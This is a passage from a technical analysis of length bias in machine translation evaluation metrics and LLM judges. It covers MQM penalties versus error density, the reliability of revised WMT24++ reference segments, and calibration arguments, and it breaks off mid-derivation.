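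The two baselines detect different faults. Comparing a clean passage with its first segment reveals false errors that build up with length. It can't reveal missed errors because the passage has none, so a judge that never reported an error would pass. The additive baseline reveals whether a judge reports fewer errors when the text is longer. But it doesn't detect a constant rate of false errors, since a judge that invented 0.4 errors per segment, regardless of the surrounding text, would match it exactly.

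Fixing one fault can therefore make the other look worse. If focus sentence prompting brought the invented evaluator up to its additive baseline, the clean passage would get 2.0 false errors and score 92 instead of 96. Tan and colleagues avoid this by dividing the total penalty by document length, so a constant rate of false errors lowers the score by the same amount at every length.

On clean text, a judge that reports fewer errors than the additive baseline predicts is more accurate, since 1.0 false errors is closer to the true count of zero than 2.0. The same shortfall can mean that the judge missed something only when the text contains known errors. If total penalties are not divided by length, an evaluator can satisfy both baselines on clean text only by reporting no errors, because zero is the only penalty that is the same for one segment and for five added together.

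## The view that scores drift with length but comparisons survive

An evaluator can fail against both baselines and still be useful. A developer comparing two translation systems has both translate the same documents, so a penalty for a long source applies equally to both, as in reranking. On this view, scores drift with length, but the drift does little harm as long as people compare texts of equal length.

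The reasoning is easy to write down. Suppose the score of a translation $y$ of a source $x$ is a part $q$ that reflects quality plus a shift $b$ that depends only on the length $l$:

$$M(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(l)$$

For two translations of the same source that are about equally long, the shift cancels:

$$M(x,y_A) - M(x,y_B) = q(x,y_A) - q(x,y_B)$$

Comparisons survive only if length shifts both translations' scores by the same amount. If good translations lose more points than bad ones as the text grows, the gap between them narrows and the order could eventually flip.

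### The same translations in longer windows

Dahan and colleagues also scored unaltered translations at several input lengths. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the best systems on this test set, and Aya23, one of the weakest, produced these translations from English into French, Spanish and German. The documents averaged 11.3 sentences.

They varied the length with sliding windows. A window of three sentences covers sentences 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, then 3 to 5, and so on to the end of the document. The evaluator scores each window as one text, and the document's score is the average over its windows. The table shows the average scores for windows of one, three, six and nine sentences.

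| Evaluator | Scale | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | penalty | 2.05 | 3.30 | 4.47 | 5.10 |
| MetricX-24 with reference | penalty | 1.86 | 3.03 | 4.17 | 4.85 |
| GEMBA-MQM | penalty | 5.66 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 5.42 |
| CometKiwi | score, 0 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| COMET | score, 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| chrF | score, 0 to 100 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 65.1 | 65.6 |

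MetricX drifts much more than the others. The QE version's penalty more than doubles, which lowers its score by 12.2 points on a 100-point scale. Dahan and colleagues attribute the drift to MetricX's training on MQM ratings.

These translations contain real errors, so the rise in penalty alone is not evidence of bias. If MetricX-24 QE added up its single-sentence penalties, it would give nine sentences a penalty of about 18.5 instead of 5.1. GEMBA-MQM, which ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini, gave nine sentences a slightly smaller penalty than one sentence. That fits Domhan and Zhu's finding that LLM judges list too few errors in long texts.

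Comparisons depend on whether the scores keep their order. Dahan and colleagues plotted the spread of document scores at each window size, and for most metrics the distribution moved up or down without getting wider. They conclude that larger windows add a consistent offset and don't change the ranking of systems.

The evidence that rankings stay intact is thin. It comes from only two systems, which are so far apart in quality that almost any usable metric should rank them correctly. Dahan and colleagues don't report the ranking at each window size. A score distribution can also keep its shape while individual documents change rank.

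### Agreement with human ratings

Older studies tested rankings on many more systems. In *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level*, Deutsch, Juraska and colleagues (2023) built paragraphs from WMT data by joining up to ten consecutive sentences that one system had translated and one annotator had rated. They added up the annotator's penalties for each paragraph and had metrics score it as one text. They then counted how often a metric and the human ratings agreed on which of two translations was better.

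Most metrics ranked systems about as well or better on ten sentences as on one, and their agreement with humans on individual paragraphs clearly rose with length. The one exception was PaLM 2, a language model prompted for a score out of 100. It gave many translations the same score, while ties in the human ratings became rarer as the paragraphs grew. A metric trained only on single sentences did as well as versions trained on paragraphs.

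Deutsch and colleagues suggest that agreement rises because random errors in the human and metric scores partly cancel out over more sentences. The rise therefore doesn't mean that metrics score long text better than short text. Comparing a metric's score for a whole paragraph with the average of its sentence scores is more informative. For the two metrics they checked, both kinds of score agreed with human ratings about equally well. In English–German, they also correlated with each other at 0.85 or higher.

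Deutsch and colleagues calculated each correlation over paragraphs with the same number of sentences, so their result supports the view that comparisons survive but can't show whether scores drift. Subtracting 8 points from the score of every ten-sentence paragraph, for example, wouldn't change the correlation. The result is therefore compatible with the falls that Zhang and colleagues measured, even though an average of sentence scores wouldn't fall as clean sentences were added. It also comes from reference-based evaluation, where Zhang and colleagues found a milder fall.

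Longer text can help QE metrics more than reference-based ones, because a reference often resolves ambiguities in a single source sentence. In "I need my hat. Where is it?", the German for "it" has to be *er*, because the German word for "hat" is masculine. A QE metric given only the second sentence can't determine this.

*SLIDE* (Raunak, Post and Kocmi, 2023) introduced the sliding-window method that Dahan and colleagues later used. CometKiwi ranked 77.0% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as the human annotators when it scored one sentence at a time. Scoring blocks of six sentences raised this to 84.3%, slightly above the 83.9% of the reference-based COMET-22. The six-sentence setting was the best of 55 combinations of window size and step, which inflates the result, but even the worst combination beat single sentences. An older QE metric gained almost nothing. On a second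 set of human ratings, the gain from blocks of six was only about two points.

CometKiwi's accuracy declined again when the blocks got too long. Truncation may explain some of this decline, since the model processes at most 512 tokens. In Chinese–English, 20% of six-sentence blocks and 64% of ten-sentence blocks exceeded that limit. Raunak and colleagues also dropped documents too short to fill a window, so the text differs slightly between window sizes.

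### Dilution and the three-sentence window

Dahan and colleagues had a different explanation for why long windows do worse. They removed, repeated or shuffled about a fifth of the sentences in each document, and counted how often a metric scored the original above the damaged version. With one-sentence windows, nearly all the metrics were right in 90–100% of cases. Accuracy generally fell as the windows grew. For removed sentences, GEMBA-MQM's accuracy was about 90% with one-sentence windows, 93% with three sentences and 75% with nine.

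They call this dilution. A bad sentence counts for less when the evaluator scores it with many good ones. If an evaluator averages over sentences, a fault that lowers one sentence's score by 18 points lowers the score of a three-sentence window by 6 and a nine-sentence window by 2.

But averaging alone can't explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which version scores higher, and under pure averaging the damaged version would always score at least slightly lower. Larger windows also overlap more, so the same fault lowers the score of more windows. Either small, irrelevant variations in the score are larger than the difference between versions, or the evaluator misses more faults in longer text, in which case the seemingly harmless dilution is partly a failure to find errors.

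Detecting faults that exist only between sentences requires larger windows. In one test, Dahan and colleagues switched some past-tense verbs to another past tense, so that each sentence was still acceptable on its own but the document became inconsistent. With single sentences, CometKiwi scored the original higher in only 32% of cases, which means it tended to favour the wrong version. With nine sentences, the figure rose to 52%, about the level of chance.

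Because one kind of fault calls for shorter windows and the other for longer ones, Dahan and colleagues recommend windows of about three sentences as a compromise. Raunak and colleagues got their best results with six sentences, but they were ranking whole systems, and a metric can rank systems well while missing many individual faults.

Fixed windows also keep the input at roughly the same length for every document, so they should reduce any length bias between long and short documents. But an evaluator reading three sentences at a time can't notice that the tenth sentence contradicts the first.

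### Comparisons that change with length

One of Dahan and colleagues' tests counts against the view that comparisons stay reliable as length increases. They replaced a comma between two independent clauses with a full stop, which splits the sentence without changing its meaning and barely changes the length of the text. The quality should stay the same, so a metric should favour the original about half the time. CometKiwi scored the split version lower in 68% of cases with single sentences and 85% with longer windows. For COMET, the rate rose from 76% to 89%.

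A shift that depends only on length can't explain this, because both versions are about equally long, so it would cancel. The comparison itself got worse with more context. How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty, which these percentages don't show. A metric that deducted a hundredth of a point for every split would have a rate of 100%. Some readers might also find the split version slightly choppy, in which case a small penalty would be fair.

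When MetricX-24 QE scored one sentence at a time, it usually gave the version with repeated sentences a higher score than the original. For Aya23's French translations, it scored the original higher in only 40% of cases, rising to 81% with three-sentence windows. German was an exception, with the original scoring higher in 57–59% of cases even with single sentences. Repeating a sentence doubles the length of the output, and Dahan and colleagues say the metric scores longer output higher because of its MQM training.

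This is the opposite of what happens on clean nested passages, where the metric's scores fall with length. It also contradicts Dahan and colleagues' explanation of the drift across window sizes, which is that the same MQM training makes longer text look worse. Both observations can be right, because repetition lengthens only the translation, while longer windows and nested passages lengthen the source too. But training on total penalties doesn't obviously explain why extra translation should improve the score, and Zhang and colleagues found that the metric slightly favours the shorter of two equally good translations.

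Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether the shift is the same for good and bad translations. They inserted one error into the first segment of each English–German and English–Chinese passage, then added clean segments as before. With a minor error, MetricX-24 QE's scores changed with length much as they had on clean text, but with a major error they changed less. A flawless translation therefore loses more points with length than a badly flawed one, so the gap between their scores narrows.

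This should usually leave the order unchanged, because a major error is worth 20 points under MQM and flawless passages lost at most 8. The order is more likely to change when two translations start out with similar scores. A fine-tuned LLM judge in the same experiment showed no consistent pattern, so the narrowing may be specific to MetricX or to learned metrics.

### Long segments in the WMT competitions

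The 2025 WMT competition is a harder test of whether comparisons survive, with long, paragraph-like segments and around 20 translation systems per language pair. Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi ordered 51.5% of system pairs correctly, about the same as chance. A sentinel metric, which never sees the translations, got 47.6%. Raunak and colleagues had measured 77.0% for the same CometKiwi model on single sentences from 2022.

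The two tests differ in more than length. The 2025 texts were deliberately difficult, each language pair had fewer segments, and the competition covered many more languages, some with little training data. Lavie and colleagues list longer segments as one possible reason for that year's unusual results but leave the question open.

Other evaluators ranked systems well on the same long segments. GPT-4.1, with a simple prompt, ordered 84.9% of pairs correctly, and MetricX-25 ordered 70.5% correctly. Whether comparisons stay accurate on long text therefore depends heavily on the evaluator.

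Several teams tried to reduce the effect of segment length, with mixed results. SEGALE-QE matches sentences with their source and averages the scores of a MetricX model, much like the method for book-length documents. It ordered 65.4% of pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the 67.3% for the QE version of MetricX-25. HW-TSC, which uses sliding windows, got 55.5%. RoBERTa-LS was instead trained on joined neighbouring segments. Each joined text was given the average of its segments' scores, weighted by length, so that adding equally good text leaves the target score unchanged. RoBERTa-LS covered only three language pairs, too few for a fair comparison with the rest.

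For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) kept the long segments and added a task in which evaluators must decide whether a segment is free of errors and so ready to publish without further checks. Evaluators judge each translation on its own, so a shift in the score doesn't cancel as it would in a comparison. If scores fall with length, a single cut-off is stricter on long segments, as in filtering. A developer could set a separate cut-off for each length, but would need texts of each length that are known to be free of errors.

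## Are the verified segments really free of errors?

The joined-passage test works only if the added segments contain no errors. Any errors in those four segments add up as the passage grows, so true quality falls and an accurate evaluator should lower its score. Errors in the first segment do no harm, because every passage contains that segment and the tester removes their penalty by subtracting the first score.

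### How the translations were made

WMT24++ extends the English test set of the 2024 WMT competition, which contains news articles, fiction, threads from the social network Mastodon and automatic transcripts of YouTube videos (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Each transcript is a single segment, so it can't supply a passage of five. That leaves 17 news articles, 8 extracts from stories and 34 Mastodon threads. The threads have at least five segments each, and the segments are short (a post, or one line of a post), so the 500-token limit probably removed few threads. Most of the passages that Zhang and colleagues tested are therefore probably social media threads.

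*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compared the original professional translations with the revised versions in 54 languages and dialects. On average, the revisers changed 42.8% of the segments, with large differences between languages. This average seems low given Zhang and colleagues' description of revisers often rewriting a translation completely, but the ten languages they studied may have had more revision than average.

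The share of changed segments doesn't measure how many errors are left. A reviser may leave a segment alone because it has no errors or because its errors are easy to miss. Revisers also stop when the text seems good enough, while MQM annotators have to look for every error, including small ones that a reviser might tolerate.

A translation agency's own assurance is also weak evidence that a translation is free of errors. Before the 2024 competition, the organisers ran GEMBA-MQM on the human reference translations, and Russian and Hindi scored worst. The Russian agency improved its translations after seeing the scores. The Hindi agency replied that its translations were flawless, but human annotators later ranked the Hindi reference in only the third-best group of translations. Both languages are in Zhang and colleagues' test. The revision for WMT24++ may have fixed the Hindi errors, but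 nobody has published a count of any that remain.

*REBEAL* uses the same revised translations and describes them as high in quality but not free of errors. Leftover errors are tolerable in its experiment because it compares each translation with a deliberately damaged copy, so they are in both. With nested passages, a leftover error can appear only in the longer one, which contains segments that the shorter one lacks.

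### How many errors it would take

Let $r$ be the average MQM penalty that careful annotators would give to a revised segment. The fifth passage has four more segments than the first, and each penalty point costs 4 points on the 100-point scale, so an accurate evaluator's score should fall by

$$4 \times 4 \times r = 16r$$

MetricX-24 QE's score fell by 4 to 8 points, depending on the language. For leftover errors to explain the whole fall, $r$ would have to be between 0.25 and 0.5, which is one unnoticed minor error in every two to four segments. One major error in every 10 to 20 segments would have the same effect. If there were only one minor error in every ten segments, the expected fall would be 1.6 points.

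The share of documents whose scores fell provides a rough cross-check. If one segment in ten contained an error, and the errors were scattered at random, 34% of the five-segment passages would have at least one error in the four added segments. If all of those passages' scores fell, and the other scores were equally likely to rise or fall, about 67% of scores would fall. With MetricX-24 QE, 80.1% fell. For that many to fall, about one segment in five would need to contain an error, which is close to the lower estimate from the average fall. Both calculations therefore point to an error rate that is high enough for a proofreader to notice, but not absurdly high.

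### What annotators find in professional translations

Annotators routinely find more errors than that in professional translations. Freitag and colleagues included human translations in their 2021 MQM study, with three annotators per segment. Two professional English–German translations received average penalties of 0.75 and 0.91 per segment. Two Chinese–English translations received 3.43 and 3.62, but these scores are weak evidence about WMT24++, because the translations are into English and the sources were mostly formal Chinese government news.

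*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) has more relevant figures, from MQM ratings of the competition's German and Spanish references. These are professional translations of the same English texts as WMT24++, but without the revision done for WMT24++. The table shows the average penalty per segment and the fall it would cause between one segment and five. For German, it uses the better of two references.

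| Translation | Penalty per segment | Expected fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, social media | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| Spanish, news | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| Spanish, literary | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| German, social media | 0.80 | 12.8 |
| German, news | 1.38 | 22.1 |
| German, literary | 0.81 | 13.0 |

(The speech texts had much higher penalties, partly because annotators compared the translations with faulty automatic transcripts. They don't matter here, since speech can't be in the test.)

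The average penalty across the three kinds of text, weighted by number of documents, is about 0.97 for German and 0.15 for Spanish. The German penalty would produce a fall of about 15 points, nearly twice the largest fall in MetricX scores for any language. If revision removed half of the German penalty, the rest would produce a fall of almost 8 points. If it removed three quarters, the expected fall would be nearly 4 points, the smallest in MetricX scores for any language. Leftover errors could therefore explain the whole German result unless the revisers were very thorough.

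In Spanish, errors left in the segments probably can't explain the fall in MetricX scores. Errors in the unrevised translation would lower the score by about 2.5 points, but it fell by at least 4 in every language. Revision should have widened that gap by removing errors.

The Spanish figure could be too low, because annotators miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators reviewed finished annotations of news translations. Those who checked their own work added 30–41% more errors, and those who checked someone else's added 55–59%. They also deleted some, so a second person's check raised the total by about a third. Raising the Spanish penalty by a third gives an expected fall of 3.3 points, still less than 4.

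However, teams of annotators can differ by much more than a third. A different company annotated the Spanish translations, under slightly different guidelines, and *REBEAL* warns that the spread in error rates between language pairs reflects annotation practice as much as quality. A team that marked 1.6 times as many errors would close the gap with MetricX's smallest fall. The Spanish result is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that leftover errors don't explain everything.

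Zhang and colleagues reply that the falls are too large to come from leftover errors, but they don't report how many errors remain in the revised translations. On the available evidence, their reply looks right for Spanish but unproven for German. For the other eight languages, there are no published MQM ratings of these texts to check it against.

### Different falls on the same passages

A stronger argument in their favour comes from comparing the evaluators. They all scored the same passages, so any real decline in quality was the same for each. Yet Qwen3-8B's scores fell further than those of the fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 in every language. Both use MQM penalties, so a difference in scale can't explain this, and at most one of them can have measured the real decline correctly.

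Qwen's steeper fall is more likely to come from false errors than from leftover errors that Gemini missed. Qwen3-8B is a small model working from a prompt, while the Gemini model was trained specifically for this task, so it would be surprising if Qwen were so much better at spotting subtle flaws in professional translations. This doesn't settle how much of Gemini's milder fall is due to false errors, since a judge can lower its score for real and false errors at the same time.

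LLM judges also tend to overlook errors, which makes leftover errors a weaker explanation than the arithmetic suggests. In Riley and colleagues' data, human annotators marked 2.7 times as many errors as the two LLM judges did, and one of those judges was a fine-tuned Gemini model from an earlier generation. If Gemini 2.0 missed errors at the same rate, the passages would need leftover errors worth about 0.3 to 0.9 penalty points per segment to explain the falls of 1.7 to 5.3 points in its scores, instead of 0.1 to 0.3 if it caught everything. This correction is crude because it comes from older judges and ordinary machine translations, but it favours Zhang and colleagues.

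The arithmetic doesn't apply to CometKiwi, whose scale has no fixed deduction for an error. Its developers trained it on direct assessments, in which a person gives a translation one overall rating without marking individual errors. A person who gives one slightly flawed segment 90 out of 100 might well give five such segments joined together 90 too. A steady rate of leftover errors would then cause little or no fall, and the fall in CometKiwi's scores would be harder to attribute to them.

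### How to verify the segments properly

The best way to find out whether the segments are free of errors is to check them. Zhang and colleagues' test has 472 documents of five segments each, or 2,360 segments across ten languages. Checking that many is quite feasible, since they paid two professionals per language to compare nearly as many pairs of paraphrases.

The annotators should be people who neither translated nor revised the text, and at least two of them should mark errors independently. Asking someone to confirm that a text is clean is riskier, because people sometimes accept what they are shown. When Riley and colleagues planted fake major errors in existing annotations, annotators left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one annotator left almost 79%. A second round, in which the annotators review each other's markings, would catch some of the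 errors each had missed.

Minor errors need the most care. They are the most likely to survive a professional revision, and Almaghout and colleagues found that human annotators agree less about them than about major errors. Annotators should therefore be able to express doubt. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators first decide whether a translation is error-free, and can answer "unsure". If they find errors, they mark them, write a minimally corrected version, and confirm that they have caught everything important. For a length test, the tester could drop any document that contains a segment marked "unsure".

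Showing annotators two translations side by side may also help. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports that annotators marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese–English this way, though part of the increase came from putting the same errors into different categories. The original and revised versions in WMT24++ would be natural pairs to compare.

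The clean text can be a machine translation. In the 2024 ratings, GPT-4's Spanish news translations had an average penalty of 0.03 per segment, compared with 0.20 for the human reference. A tester could start from whichever translation annotators found cleanest and have new annotators check it.

The annotators need to read the joined passage exactly as the evaluator will receive it, because some errors in pronouns, terminology and register appear only when segments are read in sequence. A German translation, for example, might address the reader with the formal *Sie* in one segment and the informal *du* in the next. Such errors seem to be rare in professional work. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, where annotators could see the whole document, human translations lost about 0.012 points per segment to errors of register, inconsistency and inconsistent terminology combined. Over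 four added segments, that comes to 0.2 points on the 100-point scale. The total leaves out wrong pronouns, which annotators may have recorded as mistranslations or grammar errors.

Joining segments can also create new errors. Posts and lines on Mastodon often lack a final full stop, a problem that Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues raise when they consider joining lines in future test sets. "Back from the lake" and "Photos tomorrow" are fine on separate lines but become a run-on sentence with only a space between them. An annotator who marked a minor punctuation error at each of the four joins would deduct 1.6 points, almost as much as the smallest fall for the fine-tuned Gemini model. Keeping the line breaks would avoid these errors.

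After removing the errors they find, testers should have fresh annotators check a sample of the remaining segments and publish the error rate. A fairly small sample is enough, because if annotators find no errors in $n$ randomly chosen segments, the true share of segments with errors is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues' test has around 240 segments per language. If annotators checked 240 segments and found no errors, it is likely that at most 1.25% of segments would contain an error that such a check can detect. The expected fall in score would be 0.2 points if each of those segments had one minor error, and 1 point if each had one major error. If the check did find errors, testers could subtract the expected fall from the measured one.

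The evaluator under test should not be used to choose the texts. Suppose a tester kept only documents whose first segment the evaluator had scored 100. Some of those segments would have scored 100 only because the evaluator happened not to report a false error that it would often report in similar text. The five-segment passages would not have been selected for high scores, so the average score would fall from one segment to five even if length had no effect. Choosing documents by the score of the joined passage would have the opposite effect and could hide a real fall.

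Using a similar evaluator to find faults carries a milder version of the same risk. The Russian agency revised its references after seeing scores from GEMBA-MQM, a prompted LLM judge similar to three of the judges in the length test. A translator who rewrites whatever such a judge flags may remove correct but unusual phrasing along with real errors, and similar judges will then report fewer false errors in the revised text than in ordinary good translations. An LLM judge can still help find suspicious passages, as long as human annotators decide what counts as an error and also check the segments the judge did not flag.

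## What should a score do when correct text is added?

An evaluator has to judge a joined passage from the text alone, even when annotators have confirmed that the passage is free of errors. How a good estimate should change as the passage grows depends partly on whether the score is a total penalty or an error density.

### Total penalty and error density

The total penalty and the error density (here, the total penalty divided by the number of segments) behave differently as a text grows. The table shows both measures for nested passages of a document with five 25-word segments, first with no errors and then with one minor error in the first segment.

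| Segments in passage | No errors: total | No errors: density | One minor error: total | One minor error: density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

On the 100-point scale, if the score follows the error total, the flawed passage stays at 96 when correct text is added. If the score follows the error density, it rises to 99.2. If every segment had a minor error, joining five of them would raise the total from 1 to 5 but leave the density at 1.

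The total penalty and the penalty relative to length can both stay fixed as the text grows only if the total penalty is zero, so testers who use error-free text don't have to choose between the two measures. If the text has errors, one tester could interpret a constant score as length invariance and another could interpret it as bias, depending on which measure they expect to stay fixed.

### How MQM practice handles length

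The MQM standard leaves the choice open. As Freitag and colleagues explain, it prescribes the vocabulary for errors and a file format, and everything else, including the scoring, is a suggestion. Their own scores are totals per segment, as are those in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), which introduced AutoMQM. But the 2023 WMT competition for quality estimation used a density. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), which describes one of the entries, gives the formula as

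$$\text{MQM} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 10\,n_{\text{critical}}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the length of the translation in tokens and the other terms count errors of each severity.

Translation companies and their clients usually work with densities too. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe the scoring models of the MQM Council, a group that develops the standard. They scale the total to a reference length, typically 1,000 words:

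$$\text{normed penalty} = \text{total penalty} \times \frac{1000}{\text{words in the text}}$$

The client then sets a limit on penalty points per thousand words. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might accept 5, and a buyer of technical help written by users might accept 28. A text with no errors passes at any length, but one minor error in a 25-word segment comes to 40 points per thousand words, which exceeds both limits. In the 125-word passage, the same error comes to 8, which is within the looser limit.

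Averaging densities over segments of unequal length also gives too much weight to errors in short segments. *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026), an annotation scheme tried on Arabic dialects, subtracts the penalty per word from 1 and multiplies by 100, with a minimum score of 0. Suppose a 2-word segment has one minor error, with a penalty of 1, and an 18-word segment has none. They score 50 and 100, which averages to 75. Adding up the penalties and dividing by all 20 words gives 95. Magdy and colleagues call this second rule "sum first, divide once", and use it to check that very short segments don't distort their results. It also suits joined passages, because the two segments get 95 whether the evaluator scores them as one text or the tester combines their penalties afterwards.

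The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about length. For translations from Egyptian Arabic into English, Magdy and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 66.1 on segments of up to 14 words and 80.0 on segments of more than 22, so it seems to do better on long segments. These scores correspond to about 0.34 and 0.20 penalty points per word. If the short segments averaged 10 words and the long ones 30, the penalties per segment would be about 3.4 and 6.0, and the model would seem to do worse on long segments.

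Human judgments don't clearly favour either measure. When Kocmi and colleagues compared marked errors with annotators' overall scores for single segments, raw error counts correlated more strongly with the scores than counts divided by length. That supports totals. For longer texts, Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, found something in between. They asked quality managers at three large translation programmes how many minor errors they would accept in texts of 1 to 20 pages, with 250 words to a page. The managers saw the lengths in random order and had instructions not to calculate. The number they accepted rose steeply at first and then levelled off, roughly following a logarithmic curve:

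$$E(x) = a \ln(1 + bx)$$

Here $x$ is the number of words, and an organisation chooses $a$ and $b$ to match its own standards. In one worked example, the curve allows 2 minor errors in 250 words and 5 in 1,000. It would allow about 10 in 5,000 words, whereas a fixed density would allow 25 and a fixed total would allow 5. A large translation buyer quoted by Lommel and colleagues describes the same pattern, in which one major mistranslation is enough to fail a one-page sample, but a seven-page sample should fail at three or four rather than seven.

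This evidence consists of the stated preferences of a few organisations, and a limit on acceptable errors is not a quality rating. Still, it suggests that neither measure matches expert judgment across a wide range of lengths. This doesn't affect the joined-passage test, because a text with no errors passes under all of these rules.

### Why a rational evaluator can fail the test

An evaluator that can't detect every error may reasonably expect a longer text to contain more of them. This objection applies even when the passages have no errors.

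The objection can be derived from a single property, calibration. Suppose an evaluator gives each text a probability of containing at least one error. It is calibrated if, among the texts to which it gives a probability of 30%, 30% do contain an error, and likewise for every other value. Its average probability over all texts must then equal $p$, the share of texts with an error. Let $y$ be the average probability it gives to texts with an error, and $x$ the average it gives to clean texts. Then

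$$py + (1-p)x = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{p(1-y)}{1-p}$$

Suppose that 10% of segments contain an error and that errors in different segments are independent. Then $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, of five-segment passages contain at least one error. The table shows how $x$ changes if $y$ stays at 0.7, and how high $y$ would have to be to keep $x$ at 3%.

| Segments | Texts with an error ($p$) | Average for clean texts ($x$) if $y$ = 0.7 | $y$ needed to keep $x$ at 3% |
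|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 19% | 7% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 27% | 11% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 34% | 16% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 41% | 21% | 0.95 |

A calibrated evaluator would therefore give clean five-segment passages a probability of error about six times as high as it gives clean single segments. It could avoid this only by giving the flawed passages a probability close to 1. In practice, though, evaluators often get worse at finding errors as text gets longer, as Domhan and Zhu found for LLM judges.

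Keeping $y$ at 0.7 may be too pessimistic, because a long flawed passage can contain several errors, which makes it easier to recognise. If the evaluator instead assesses each segment as accurately as before and combines the results by the rules of probability, $x$ for clean passages is $1 - (1 - 0.033)^5$, or about 16%, and $y$ rises to 0.78. The increase is smaller but still large.

The assumption of independence matters more. Lommel and colleagues warn that translation errors are neither independent nor evenly spread, and that some errors trigger others. If half of the documents had no errors and the other half had errors in 20% of their segments, 34% of five-segment passages would contain an error. With $y$ at 0.7, $x$ would be 15%. If every document had errors either in all of its segments or in none, $p$ would stay at 10% and $x$ wouldn't rise. Real data lie between independence and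 this extreme. In the human ratings that Zhang and colleagues examined, perfect scores became rarer as texts got longer, so $p$ does rise with length.

The derivation also assumes that the evaluator is calibrated on ordinary translations, many of which contain errors, whereas the test uses professionally revised ones. An evaluator that could detect this careful revision would be justified in predicting fewer errors at every length.

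### From probabilities to penalties

The argument also applies to evaluators that return a penalty or a score instead of a probability, as most do. Let $e$ be an evaluator's average expected penalty for a clean segment. If the evaluator estimates the total penalty and treats segments as independent, its expected penalty for five clean segments is $5e$. By the same arithmetic as for leftover errors, the score then falls by $16e$ points from one segment to five, so an $e$ between 0.25 and 0.5 would produce the fall in MetricX-24 QE's scores. That is small compared with the average penalty of 2.05 that the metric gave single sentences of ordinary machine translation in Dahan and colleagues' experiment. Rational estimation could therefore explain the size of the fall as well as its direction.

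But an evaluator that worked exactly this way would also match the additive baseline, and MetricX's penalties on ordinary machine translations grow much more slowly than that baseline. So MetricX's estimates are at best a rough version of the rational ones.

The objection is much weaker if the score is a density. An expected total of $5e$ over five segments is still $e$ per segment, so the best estimate of density for a clean passage is the same at every length. Clean text has a true total and a true density of zero, but only the estimated total grows with length. An evaluator trained to predict density, as Zhang and colleagues tried with MetricX, could therefore do better on the test without getting any better at finding errors.

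The penalty $5e$ is an average, and a metric trained to minimise squared error should learn to predict averages, so it should deduct a little for errors that might be there. An evaluator that reported the most likely penalty would not make this deduction. In the example, 59% of five-segment passages are clean, so zero is the most likely penalty even before the evaluator has looked for errors. An LLM judge that lists only the errors it rates as likely is closer to this second kind of evaluator. The falls in the judges' scores are therefore harder to explain as rational caution, and more likely to come from false errors.

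### The trade-off behind the objection

The equation for $x$ appears in a proof about risk scores, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set three conditions for scoring two groups of people: the scores should be calibrated within each group, people who are not arrested again should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who are.

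For each group, calibration gives an equation linking $x$ and $y$, whose graph is a straight line. If the groups have different rates of rearrest, their lines cross only at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which means perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold together only if the groups have the same rate or the scores are always right. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal rates or nearly perfect prediction.

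Short and long texts can stand for the two groups, and containing an error can stand for rearrest. Length invariance on clean text then corresponds to the condition that people who are not rearrested get the same average score in both groups. A calibrated evaluator can still pass the joined-passage test, because the test ignores flawed texts. But the theorem implies that if the evaluator is imperfect, it can pass only by treating flawed texts of different lengths differently, such as by giving short ones an average error probability of 0.70 and long ones 0.95.

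The dispute over length bias resembles the one over COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. Critics pointed out that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, while defenders replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that the two sides were applying different fairness conditions, and deliberately don't recommend which one to give up.

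Researchers could check calibration by taking ordinary translations with human ratings, grouping them by the penalty an evaluator predicts, and comparing short and long texts within each group. If short and long texts with a predicted penalty of 2 both average 2 in the human ratings, the evaluator is calibrated at that level, and its lower scores for long clean passages result from imperfect knowledge. If the long texts average only 1, the evaluator overestimates errors in long text, and calibration can't justify the lower scores. Zhang and colleagues did not report this comparison.

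### Noise at the top of the scale

Even an evaluator that made no allowance for likely errors could fail the test, because a flawless text is already at the top of the scale. Random misjudgments of a mediocre translation can raise or lower its score, and over many texts they roughly cancel out. Misjudgments of a perfect translation can only lower the score. (At the other end of the scale, noise can only help a text that deserves the maximum penalty of 25.)

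Suppose an evaluator's estimate of the penalty for a clean text varies normally around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and it reports every negative estimate as zero. Its average penalty is then

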